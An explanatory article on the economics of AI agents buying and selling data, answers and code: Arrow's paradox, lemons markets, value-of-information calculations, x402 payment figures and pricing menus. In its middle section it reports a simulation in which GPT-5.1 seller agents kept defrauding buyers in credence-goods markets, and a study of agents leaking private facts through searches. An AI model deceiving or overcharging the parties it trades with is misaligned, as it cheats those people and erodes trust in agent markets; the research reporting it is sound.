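# Pricing and verifying information traded between AI agents

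## Why information is hard to sell, and what AI agents change

AI agents are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out tasks for a person or organisation (the agent's principal). Some now buy data, answers and code from one another as they work, often from strangers and for a few cents at a time. These are information goods. Buyers pay for their content or function, and each extra copy costs almost nothing to make.

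Suppose a research agent is preparing a briefing on battery makers and needs to know whether a certain factory changed its cathode supplier last spring. A stranger's agent offers to sell it the answer for three cents. If the research agent reads the answer before paying, it has little reason to pay. If it pays first, it may get a guess, the right answer about the wrong factory, or nothing. It could check the answer against trade filings, but the computation for searching and reading them might well cost more than three cents, and it would be doing the work it paid the seller to do.

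### The disclosure paradox

Information is hard to sell because a buyer cannot know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for free. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic statement of this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). It is known as the disclosure paradox, also called Arrow's paradox or the buyer's inspection paradox.

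Arrow came to this problem while asking whether competitive markets would invest enough in invention. He thought they would not. Richard Nelson had taken a similar view in a 1959 paper on basic scientific research, which Arrow cited. Nelson wanted basic findings in the public domain because they often make many inventions possible, and nobody can predict which ones. Much later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he stood by most of this but conceded that inventors had managed to patent some basic results.

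Sellers also face a problem, because any one buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and end the seller's monopoly. Arrow thought patents and similar rights help only in part, because using information in production tends to reveal some of it. He saw some good in this, since another copy costs almost nothing and society does best when existing information circulates freely. But if it does, nobody has a reason to pay for producing new information.

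Arrow noted that the paradox would disappear if the seller kept control over how the information was used after showing it, because seeing the information would no longer give the buyer free use of it. But a human buyer cannot return information after reading it.

The problem is less severe for some purchases than for others. The research agent wrote its own question, so it has a fair idea of what a correct answer would be worth, but it has no assurance that this particular answer is correct. Someone selling an unsolicited business idea is worse off, because even describing the idea may give it away.

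### The market for lemons

A buyer who cannot inspect information before paying may, as Arrow suggested, estimate its value from the average for similar information in the past. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to analyze what can happen when every buyer pays for the average. The owner knows whether a car is a bad one, a "lemon", but the buyer does not. This difference in knowledge about a good's quality is called information asymmetry.

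Suppose the quality of goods is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller values a good at its quality, so the owner of a good of quality 60 won't sell for less than 60. Buyers value each good at 1.5 times its quality. All goods are worth more to buyers than to their owners, so if everyone could see quality, they would all be sold.

Now hide the quality from buyers, so that a single price p has to cover everything. Owners of goods better than p keep them. The goods still on offer have qualities between 0 and p, with an average of p/2, and to a buyer the average one is worth

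1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p.

At a price of 60, the average good is worth only 45 to buyers, so they will pay no more than that. Owners whose goods are worth between 45 and 60 to them then withdraw. The average quality drops to 22.5, which buyers value at 33.75, and more owners withdraw. The price falls by another quarter each round, and no price above zero is stable. Raising the price doesn't help, because even at 100 or more, when every owner takes part, the average good is worth only 75 to buyers.

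If buyers could see quality, the average trade would create a gain of 25, because the good is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the buyer. When they can't, that whole gain is lost. Akerlof, who ran the calculation with qualities from 0 to 2, counted this loss as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose, because bad goods passed off as good ones drive out legitimate business. The extent of the collapse depends on the numbers. If buyers valued goods at more than twice their quality, the average good would be worth more than its price and trade would continue.

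### What a seller gives up by selling a copy

In the model, owners of good cars refuse low prices because selling a car means giving it up. The seller of a dataset, however, sells a copy and keeps the original. If sellers had no other costs, owners of excellent data would sell at any price above zero, the whole range from 0 to 100 would stay on the market, and a buyer could reasonably pay up to 75 for a dataset picked at random.

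So the lowest price a seller of information will accept must have a different basis from a car owner's. For an answer made to order, it is mostly the cost of searching and computation, which a seller won't take on without a prospect of recovering it. For information that already exists, it is the loss of exclusivity, because each buyer can compete with the seller or pass the information on. A trading signal can lose most of its value this way, while a currency conversion loses none.

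Suppose the two costs together equal a fraction *a* of the good's quality. At price p, sellers offer every good with quality up to p/*a* or 100, whichever is lower. When p/*a* is no more than 100, the average good on offer is worth 0.75p/*a* to a buyer, so trade can survive as long as *a* is no more than 0.75. With *a* at 0.5 and a price of 50, every good is on offer and the average one is worth 75. With *a* at 0.9, the market unravels as Akerlof's does. Cheap copying therefore gives a market in information some protection from the lemons problem, but that protection is weakest for information that is valuable because few people have it.

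When work is done to order, the seller also chooses its quality after seeing the price. If the buyer can't tell a sound answer from a plausible guess, the guess is the cheapest thing to send, however high the price. Language models produce plausible guesses for almost nothing, so any number of sellers can enter the market with them. If a right answer is worth five cents to the research agent and a wrong one is worth nothing, paying three cents makes sense only when at least 60% of such offers are right.

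### Search, experience and credence goods

Goods are usually classified by when the buyer can judge their quality, if ever. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces this classification to Phillip Nelson (a different Nelson) in 1970 and to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973. A buyer can judge a search good by inspecting it before the purchase, but can judge an experience good only by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. With a credence good, the buyer may not know the quality even afterwards. For example, a car owner can tell that the car runs again after a repair, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

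Sellers of credence goods can commit three kinds of fraud, all of which carry over to AI agents. In undertreatment, the seller does too little, such as making a quick guess when the question called for research. In overtreatment, the seller does too much, such as a long and costly model run when a lookup would have settled the question. In overcharging, the seller bills for work that never happened, such as charging for a large model but running a small one.

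Data, answers and code each spread across the whole classification:

| | Visible on inspection (search) | Shows in use (experience) | May never show (credence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Format, coverage, missing values | Whether a forecast built on it improves | Whether the seller invented some of the records |
| Answers | The factors of a large number | Tomorrow's weather | A legal opinion; a statement that no earlier patent exists |
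| Code | Whether it passes the buyer's tests | Crashes under real load | A back door that nobody has yet used |

A buyer who reads an answer before paying already has the answer, whereas a shopper who tries on a coat must still buy it to keep it. Sellers of information therefore refuse inspection. Information that a buyer could have judged at a glance becomes, in practice, an experience good, meaning that the buyer can judge its quality only after buying it.

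The buyer's abilities matter too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a patient with medical training may have no credence problem, and the same goes for an agent that can rerun a calculation. But when an answer sells for three cents, the verification cost (the money, computation and time needed to find out whether a good is what the seller said) matters as much as ability. If checking the answer costs ten cents, a buyer who could check it has good reason not to, and sellers can anticipate this.

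### Four questions

"Can the buyer trust the seller?" runs together several questions that have different remedies:

- Is the information relevant to the buyer's task?
- Is it correct?
- Will it arrive once the buyer has paid?
- Will the buyer, having seen it, use it without paying?

Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. An accurate answer about the wrong factory is irrelevant to the buyer. An escrow service can guarantee that a file arrives, but the file may still be worthless. Letting the buyer inspect the information settles whether it is relevant and sometimes whether it is correct, but also gives the buyer a chance to take it without paying.

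*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a sale can fail in x402, an open protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request, usually in a dollar-backed digital coin. The provider may do the work before the payment is final and go unpaid, or it may take the payment and withhold the result.

### What agents change

Arrow's paradox assumes that buyers cannot forget what they have read, but software can come closer to doing so. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) simulated a marketplace in which buyers' agents read the full text on offer and then forget whatever they decide not to buy. The seller has to trust that the agents will forget, and in the simulation the marketplace enforces this. Between strangers, a secure enclave, which is hardware that runs a program while hiding its data from the machine's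 owner, might enforce the forgetting. Agents can also read far more offers in full than a person would have patience for.

AI agents can trade in sums too small for card payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard American online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a three-cent answer, that fee is about ten times the price.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a trade-off in which agents make it cheaper to find, contract for and pay for a service, but add costs of verification and governance. Identity is one example. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that counter the lemons problem, and a brand works partly because disappointed customers can stop buying from it. But an operator can give an agent a new name, or run a thousand copies under a thousand names, and customers then avoid a name the operator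 has already dropped. On 3 August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agent identities in a public registry across 26 blockchains. The blockchain with the most registrations had about one feedback record for every twenty identities, so a buyer there would usually find no track record.

AI agents can also fool other people's agents. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, put agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 into simulated credence-goods markets with four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a small or a big problem, with equal odds, and did not know which. Sellers could provide a treatment that cost them 2 and fixed only small problems, or one that cost them 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6.

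When the agents met only once, most of these markets broke down, except where a liability rule forced sellers to fix the problem or where sellers were instructed to care about overall welfare. Over sixteen rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered the market, but sellers without such instructions kept cheating. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers from round to round made little consistent difference.

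The GPT-5.1 buyers generally focused on the price and ignored the seller's incentives. In the version of the market where buyers can see which treatment they received, a seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. If the second price rises to 9, the seller earns 3 on the expensive treatment, so a self-interested seller will recommend it to everybody. A buyer can predict this by comparing the two prices. These results come from one model in a stylised game, and newer models may do better. Giving sellers kinder instructions worked best, but this is hard to use between strangers because a buyer can't easily see the seller's instructions.

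### How large the market is

x402 carried more than 100 million payments, worth $24 million, in the seven months after its launch in May 2025, according to Li and colleagues. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted about 1,500 cumulative payments by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, the blockchain where many of these payments are made. More than 87% were for less than ten cents.

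Much of this is probably not trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They classed 21% as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% moved within clusters of linked wallets. Those payments may be innocent, such as a platform's internal bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of independent customers. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name, though up to $20.3 million might be genuine. Inflating the count is cheap because the intermediaries that relay the payments also cover the network fees. The researchers estimate that reproducing the entire record would take about $355,583 in fees.

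Even a real purchase may not come from an agent, because an ordinary script leaves the same payment record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million in x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025 and excluded about half as self-payments, bulk transfers or payments to sellers with hardly any customers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder appeared to come from agents, which were moving roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Hodge classified a wallet as a script if it kept paying the same price, so the analysis may miss agents that use a single service repeatedly. The figures also exclude purchases through ordinary accounts and other payment systems, which don't appear on a public ledger.

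Recent monthly totals are also modest. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 (about 5.5 cents each), with 16,892 paying wallets and 84,314 receiving ones. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* covers 209,021 services listed as of 2 December 2026, fewer than half of which had any measured use. Over 30 days, they received 3.15 million calls, worth $74,931 at published prices. This total is not settled revenue, and a single service accounts for nearly half of it. The average published price was 3.3 cents a call.

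## Working out what information is worth to the buyer

Whether three cents is a good price for an answer depends on what the buyer would have done without it. In the form Ronald Howard gave the idea in 1966, the value of information is the best expected payoff a buyer can reach after receiving a signal, averaged over all the signals it might receive, minus the best expected payoff it can reach without one:

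V = E[ max E(payoff | signal) ] − max E(payoff),

where each maximum runs over the buyer's possible actions.

Suppose an agent has a patch for a program with a bug. Deploying the patch pays 100 cents if the bug is in module A and loses 60 if it isn't. Doing nothing pays 0. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely. Without more information, deploying has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 cents, so the agent deploys. If the agent could find out for certain whether the bug is in module A, it would deploy only when the patch works, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 cents. That information is worth 50 − 20 = 30 cents to the agent.

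That figure is the most the agent should pay, and no other test or expert opinion on the bug's location can be worth more. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes using the concept to set such a limit. The agent can reject any offer priced above 30 without checking how good the seller is.

Most answers are imperfect. Suppose an answer is right with probability *a*, wherever the bug is. If the answer is "in A", the agent deploys and expects 100*a* − 60(1 − *a*). If it is "not in A", the agent does nothing. Each answer comes up half the time, so the value is

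0.5 × (160*a* − 60) − 20 = 80*a* − 50.

An answer that is 80% accurate is worth 14 to the buyer, but its value falls to zero at 62.5% accuracy or less, because the agent would then do best to deploy whatever the answer was. An answer that is right 60% of the time is still evidence, but it wouldn't change this buyer's decision.

The value of an answer depends on more than the seller's accuracy, because the two kinds of mistake lose the buyer different amounts. Consider two sellers who are each right 80% of the time. The first never misses a bug in A but wrongly blames A in 40% of the other cases, and its answer is worth 18. The second never wrongly blames A but misses 40% of the bugs there, and its answer is worth 10. If the stakes were reversed, with 60 to gain and 100 to lose, the second seller would be better. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source is at least as good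 as another for every possible decision only when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. For other pairs, which source is better depends on the buyer.

### Before and after reading

The 14 cents is an average that the agent works out before seeing the answer. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a separate formula for the value once the buyer has seen the content. It uses what the buyer now knows to compare the best action with the one the buyer would have taken without the content.

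If the 80% answer is "in A", the agent deploys, as it would have anyway, so the answer is worth nothing. If the answer is "not in A", the chance that the patch works is only 20% and deploying has an expected payoff of −28, so the agent avoids an expected loss of 28 by not deploying. Averaging 0 and 28 gives the answer an expected value of 14.

If the buyer reads first and then pays what the content proved to be worth, a seller earns nothing for confirming that the bug is in A, so the seller has a reason to report that the bug is elsewhere. Such a scheme can also reward a seller for omitting context that would weaken its claim.

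The same approach measures uncertainty as the amount the buyer expects to lose by not knowing the truth. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* shows that when both measures come from the same decision, the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected value of the news. The patching agent starts with 30 cents of uncertainty. An 80% answer leaves 12 cents if it is "in A" and 20 cents if it is "not in A". The average is 16 cents, so the answer removes 14 cents of uncertainty on average.

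Information can be important and still have no value in this sense. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks in which a solver computes what each missing fact is worth. In one, a change in the price of glucose syrup cuts a candy maker's best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. Learning the new price is worth nothing, because the best blend of ingredients stays the same. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so learning it has value.

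### What distrust costs an honest seller

Now suppose that 30% of sellers give answers no better than a coin toss, and the buyer can't tell them from sellers who are right 80% of the time. The chance that a given answer is right falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%, and its value to the buyer falls to 6.8. That is the most an honest seller can now charge, although a buyer who trusted it would pay up to 14. An honest seller whose work costs 8 will leave the market, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's model.

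Even if the buyer could spot the noise and ignore it, it would gain 14 cents from only 70% of sellers, an average of 9.8 cents. Acting on the noise lowers the average further, to 6.8 cents, because an agent that follows a coin toss does 10 cents worse on average than one that simply deploys. Once 58% of sellers send noise, an answer from a random seller is worth nothing.

### Why a second opinion may add little

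The agent could buy independent answers from two sellers, each 80% accurate. It would then do nothing if both answers were "not in A" and deploy otherwise. The two answers together are worth 17.2, only 3.2 more than the 14 that the first is worth alone. The second answer helps only when the first is "not in A" and the second disagrees. A third independent answer adds about 4.5, more than the second did, because it can break a tie.

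This assumes that the two sellers answer independently. If the second seller copied the first, its answer adds nothing. If there is a 90% chance that it did, the second answer adds 0.32, and a buyer that treats it as independent confirmation will pay ten times what it is worth. Two agents with different names may run the same model or search the same index, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

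Different facts can also overlap or depend on each other. Tang and colleagues measure a fact's value by how much the safest plan can still lose while the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a task about driving passengers, the time by which one vehicle must return scores 0.353 for a planner that has only the original records, but 0.007 for one that already knows the other missing facts. The score for a 25-minute limit on each ride instead rises from 0 to 0.141. A seller therefore can't list what an item is worth, even to a known buyer with a known task, without knowing what else the buyer has learned.

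### The costs of buying

The buyer must subtract four things from the value of an answer: its price, the cost of the tokens used to read it, the cost of checking it, and the value of any information the question reveals. Suppose the patching agent faces the market with 30% noise, where an answer is worth 6.8. The price is 3 and reading costs 0.4, which leaves 3.4 before subtracting for checking and disclosure.

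Checking an answer can raise the value of the purchase as well as its cost. Suppose a test reveals whether an answer is noise. Running it on "in A" is pointless, since the agent will deploy anyway. After "not in A", there is a 30% chance that the answer is noise, and finding that out lets the agent go back to deploying, which is worth 20, so the test is worth up to 6. If it costs 2 and the agent runs it only on "not in A" answers, which come up half the time, it adds 3 and costs 1 on average. With the test, the purchase is worth 5.4.

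The harm from what the question reveals can easily outweigh that. Asking a stranger whether the bug is in module A reveals that the program has a bug and where the owner suspects it is. If there is a 1% chance that this leads to an attack costing $6, the expected loss is 6 cents, and the agent shouldn't ask.

### What a question gives away

*Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) describes an imagined agent that shops for a used car and buys evidence in stages: £0.25 for a summary of the service history, £1.50 for fuller records, and a £20 deposit towards an independent inspection only if the car still looks good. The prices are illustrative, and nobody has built this market. Ventirozos and Shardlow think the record of payments would help sellers focus on buyers that have already spent £3 to £5, and that sellers could learn from each query what to charge. But the same record weakens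 the buyer's position when it negotiates over the car.

Questions can also expose facts the buyer never meant to mention. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents 1,001 multi-step tasks, most of which mixed a company's private documents with public web pages. A second model saw only the agents' web searches and tried to infer the private facts. In one example, an agent searches for a grocer's traffic growth in 2020 and then for something else involving the figure 15%. Neither search reveals the growth figure on its own, but together they suggest it was 15%.

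Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, leaked at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Training it to avoid searches that reveal private facts cut this to 6.5% and raised its accuracy on the tasks from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for accuracy alone made the leaks worse, and instructions to protect privacy worked for some models but not others. Gurung and colleagues call the set-up a stress test. They designed the tasks to induce leaks, and the observer saw every search, whereas a seller normally sees only the questions it receives.

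Payment intermediaries may see more than any one seller. According to *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026), each x402 payment request carries a web address, a description and a reason for the payment to both the seller's server and the facilitator, the intermediary that settles the payment. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that three facilitators handled about 71% of x402 volume as of May 2026.

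Stantchev tested a filter that removes personal data from requests before they go out. It caught every email address, bank account number, card number and US social security number, but only 55% of people's names, largely because a name inside a web address ("john-smith") lacks the capitals and surrounding words that the software relies on. He generated the 2,000 test requests and put personal data in 36% of them, an estimate of the real rate rather than a measurement. Even a perfect version of such a filter would let the patching agent's question through, since the location of a bug isn't personal data.

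### The reverse information paradox

In July 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, generalized the problem that a buyer's questions can reveal what it knows. His essay *The Reverse Information Paradox* reverses Arrow's paradox, arguing that a buyer of AI risks giving knowledge away in order to use what it has bought. In addition to the money it pays, a company must supply knowledge to make a model useful, including its prompts and above all its corrections when the model is wrong. Nadella proposes a boundary that no such data crosses without consent. The company would also keep its own tests and records and stay able to switch models.

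Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Microsoft sells products that do this. Palantir does too, and its chief executive made a similar complaint that month. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* accepts the core of the argument but adds that Microsoft helped create the problem by investing billions in OpenAI and building an assistant that has extensive access to companies' files.

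Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the parallel with Arrow is loose. Arrow's paradox can prevent a sale, while Nadella's buyer still gets what it paid for. If the buyer can estimate the loss from disclosure, it can subtract that loss as another cost, like the 6 cents in the patch example.

George (2026) argues in *Learning by Transacting* that the buyer often can't estimate what the data it reveals is worth, because the data becomes valuable only when the provider combines it with other customers' data, which the buyer never sees. According to the paper, companies reveal too much if the main effect is to help their rivals and too little if the main effect is to improve models for everyone, and only evidence can settle which effect is larger. The provider may also be paying for the data. In George's model, a provider that values the data sells its service below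 cost to attract it, so a customer who pays extra to have nothing retained gives up that discount.

The argument is strongest for a company that sends years of work and corrections to one provider that keeps them. A stranger selling a single answer for three cents sees one question and no corrections, so the buyer reveals little unless the question is damaging by itself, such as one that points to an unpatched bug. Nolan notes that these worries may push companies towards open-weight models, which they can run themselves. That would keep their data from a model provider, but an agent that buys an outside answer still has to tell the seller what it wants to know.

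### How well agents estimate these quantities

The calculation needs an estimate of how likely the seller is to be right. The simplest source is the seller's own forecast. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested whether such forecasts are accurate, using 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. Six models each read a task and stated their chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would need. Fradkin and Krishnan then compared the forecasts with actual runs.

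They also used the forecasts to simulate an auction. A model won a job if its bid was below a randomly drawn ceiling of up to $1, and it lost $2 if it then failed. It bid its break-even price, (token cost + $2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*, where *p* is its stated chance of success.

| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Profit per task | Profit if it knew which tasks it could solve |
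|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | $0.050 | $0.375 |

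The six models were about equally good at the work, but their predictions differed widely. Only the two Claude models predicted their success better than someone who assumed the average success rate for every task. All six underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks. If their success rate were the same on the patch question, an answer from either would be worth about 14.5 cents. A buyer that trusted their forecasts would pay up to 24.3 cents for Gemini's answer and 0.6 cents for GPT-5.2's.

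Understating its chance of success made a model bid higher in the auction and so win less often. With a token cost of 10 cents, a stated chance of 63.2% gives a bid of $1.32, which is above any possible ceiling, while the true rate of 80.6% gives 61 cents. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of its auctions and Gemini won 84.6%. Overconfidence helped in this design because each model bid alone and so could not take a job from a better-suited rival. When the six models competed for 50 real jobs, they solved 29 in the first run and 23 in a rerun. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini winning jobs that suited other models better.

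Showing each model a summary of its past results cut the average gap between stated and actual success from about 11 percentage points to 6. Profits barely changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The summary corrected a model's general over- or underconfidence, but helped it much less to predict which tasks it would fail.

Buying agents have a similar weakness, separate from any bias in how they judge content they have read. In a November 2026 benchmark, Tang and colleagues gave four recent models incomplete planning problems and a simulated person to question. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that would not.

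Prices and budgets don't reliably stop agents from buying too much or too little information. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), agents could buy a cheap local search for 18 units or deep research for 260. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Anthropic's Sonnet exceeded its budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. GPT-5.4 bought too little. It never bought deep research on 115 questions that required it, and a larger budget raised the rate only to 3%. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that most models make fewer tool calls when each call costs more, but still exceed their call limit.

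Small models can do the arithmetic. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) used a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize and each peek inside a box shrinks the prize by a set fraction. If each peek shrinks it by 10%, the best rule is to keep checking until one box is more than 90% likely to hold the prize. Qwen3-8B could follow the best rule when it was given the correct probabilities, but it was poor at estimating probabilities for real questions. Its stated confidence on a set of factual questions was off by an average of 62 percentage points, which a simple statistical correction fitted to past answers reduced to 3.

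Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents calculate the value of a question before asking a user, in tasks ranging from flight booking to medical diagnosis. These agents matched or beat agents that used the best hand-tuned confidence threshold, without tuning for each new task.

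## How sellers set a price

Buyers won't pay more for information than it is worth to them. For ordinary goods, the cost of making one more unit sets a lower limit on the price, but one more copy of a dataset costs almost nothing. If a seller spends $1,000 compiling a dataset, that comes to $100 per customer with ten customers and 10 cents with 10,000. The seller can't derive a price from this cost without knowing how many customers there will be, and that depends on the price.

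Pricing data by the income it will bring is also hard. *DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of data marketplaces, points out that the same data earns different amounts in different uses and that its owner can sell it many times.

The price also shouldn't depend on the answer. The patching agent gains 28 cents from learning "not in A" and nothing from learning "in A". A seller who charged 20 cents for "not in A" and 1 cent for "in A" would reveal the answer by quoting the price. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme (2012), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information*, call the simplest alternative a sealed envelope, where the seller fixes one price in advance and the buyer opens the envelope after paying.

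### Competition and resale

Suppose two sellers have the same answer, worth 14 cents to the buyer, and each can deliver it at a cost of a tenth of a cent. If one charges 10 cents, the other can take the sale at 9, and the undercutting can continue until the price is close to a tenth of a cent. *Competition, Persuasion, and Search* (Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2026) models brokers who sell reports to someone searching for a good product, such as a used car. At least two of the brokers end up giving full reports away if past dealings don't affect anyone's behaviour. If they do, the brokers may keep prices up without an explicit agreement.

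Prices fall less when the sellers' answers differ. Once the patching agent has one answer, a second independent answer is worth another 3.2 cents to it, so two competing sellers can charge 3.2 cents each. If one charged more, the agent would be better off buying only from the other seller. But if both sellers run the same model and always agree, the price falls to the cost of delivery.

When buyers can resell information, a seller's first customer can become its competitor. Suppose ten buyers each value an answer at 5 cents, so the seller could earn 50 cents if resale were impossible. With resale, the first buyer can offer the answer to the other nine, and competition between the two holders drives the price down. In the model from *Reselling information* (2024), the original seller then earns a significant amount from at most one buyer, or about 5 cents in this example.

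That result assumes that traders' behaviour depends only on who currently has the information. If their behaviour can also depend on what happened earlier, the seller can collect payment from most buyers before releasing anything and earn nearly as much as it would without resale. But those buyers have to pay for information that no customer has seen yet.

### Exclusivity, freshness and speed

Selling to only one buyer makes sense when sharing destroys much of the value. If a trading signal is worth 100 to a trader when no one else has it, but only 30 to each of two traders who share it, an exclusive sale earns 100 and selling to both earns 60. The exclusive buyer has to trust the seller not to sell the signal again in secret, since a second sale would cost the seller almost nothing.

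Data that goes out of date quickly is hard to resell, which protects the seller's price. If a data feed loses half its value every ten seconds, and a reseller needs twenty seconds to find a customer and pass the data on, the copy is worth a quarter of the original. Fast delivery also protects the price, because an agent that must act within two seconds can't use a cheaper answer that takes five. But agents also make resale faster, so sellers may have to update their data more often to keep the same advantage.

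### Menus of better and worse versions

A seller who doesn't know what each buyer would pay can offer several versions and let the buyers sort themselves. Suppose there is a full dataset and a noisy version of it, and two buyers, H and L, value them as follows, in cents:

| | Full data | Noisy version |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer H | 30 | 14 |
| Buyer L | 16 | 12 |

A seller that offers one version at one price can earn at most 32, by selling the full data to both buyers at 16. At a price of 30, only H would buy. If the seller instead offers the noisy version at 12 and the full data at 28, it can earn 40.

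Babaioff and colleagues set two conditions for such a menu. Each buyer must do at least as well as if it bought nothing, and no buyer may prefer the version meant for another. H gains 30 − 28 = 2 from the full data and 14 − 12 = 2 from the noisy version, so it has no reason to switch. A price slightly below 28 would make H strictly prefer the full data. L breaks even on the noisy version and would lose 12 by buying the full data.

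The more H values the noisy version, the less the seller can charge for the full one. If H valued the noisy version at 22, it would gain 10 by buying it at 12. The full data could then cost no more than 20, and the seller would earn 32 from the menu, the same as from a single price. With the values in the table, the menu earns more than any single price only when between 25% and 86% of buyers are like H.

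Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018) analysed menus of information for buyers who start with different beliefs. Such menus can be wasteful. Suppose there are two buyers, L and H. The seller gives L a noisy version worth 12 to L, although a full copy would be worth 16 to L and would cost the seller nothing. The seller adds the noise only to stop H from buying the cheap version.

Agents that buy under several names can get around the menu. If the seller adds fresh noise to each copy, H can buy two noisy copies for 24 and average them. H does better this way than by buying the full data at 28 if the pair is worth more than 26 to H. The seller can prevent this by putting the same noise in every copy.

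Versions of information can also differ in what they leave out, because a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already has. *Selling Supplemental Information* (Skënderaj, 2025) gives the example of a concert promoter. Students make up 30% of the potential customers and would pay $50, while professionals make up the other 70% and would pay $100. Charging everyone $100 earns an average of $70 per potential customer. A dataset that identified the students would let the promoter charge each group its own price and earn $85, so the dataset is worth $15 per potential customer.

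In the example, some promoters already know which customers live in houses and which live in apartments. Most people in houses are professionals, so these promoters earn $73.40 by charging people in houses $100 and people in apartments $50. Full data is worth only $11.60 to them. The only married customers are students in houses and professionals in apartments. Data on who is married is therefore worth nothing by itself, but combined with the housing data it identifies every student.

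A broker can sell the full data for $15 and the marriage data for $11.60, and each promoter will buy the right one. If half the promoters have the housing data, the broker earns $13.30 on average, compared with $11.60 from the best single price for full data. Skënderaj proves that a broker can always capture the full value this way when the buyer chooses between two actions, but not always when there are more. The broker needs a good idea of what data its customers might already have.

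### Selling in stages

A seller can also release information piece by piece and charge along the way. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, consider an expert who can prove her competence to a firm but risks not being paid once she has. They show when her best strategy is to give away part of the proof and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs". She still captures only part of the proof's value unless a third party helps.

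If a seller delivers a set of records worth 30 cents in ten parts at 3 cents each, either side can cheat the other out of only about 3 cents by stopping early. A yes-or-no answer is harder to divide, but the seller can make part of the disclosure random.

In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, adapted here to software, an agent must decide whether to install a program. Installing it pays 100 cents if the program is sound and loses 800 if it is faulty. Rejecting it pays 100 if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound. Based on private evidence, half the buyers believe the chance of a fault is 40%, and the other half believe it is 60%. Without more information, both groups reject the program, with expected payoffs of 40 and 60. A buyer who knew the truth would always get 100, so the information is worth 60 to the optimistic buyers and 40 to the worried ones. A seller who charges everyone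 the same price earns at most 40 per buyer.

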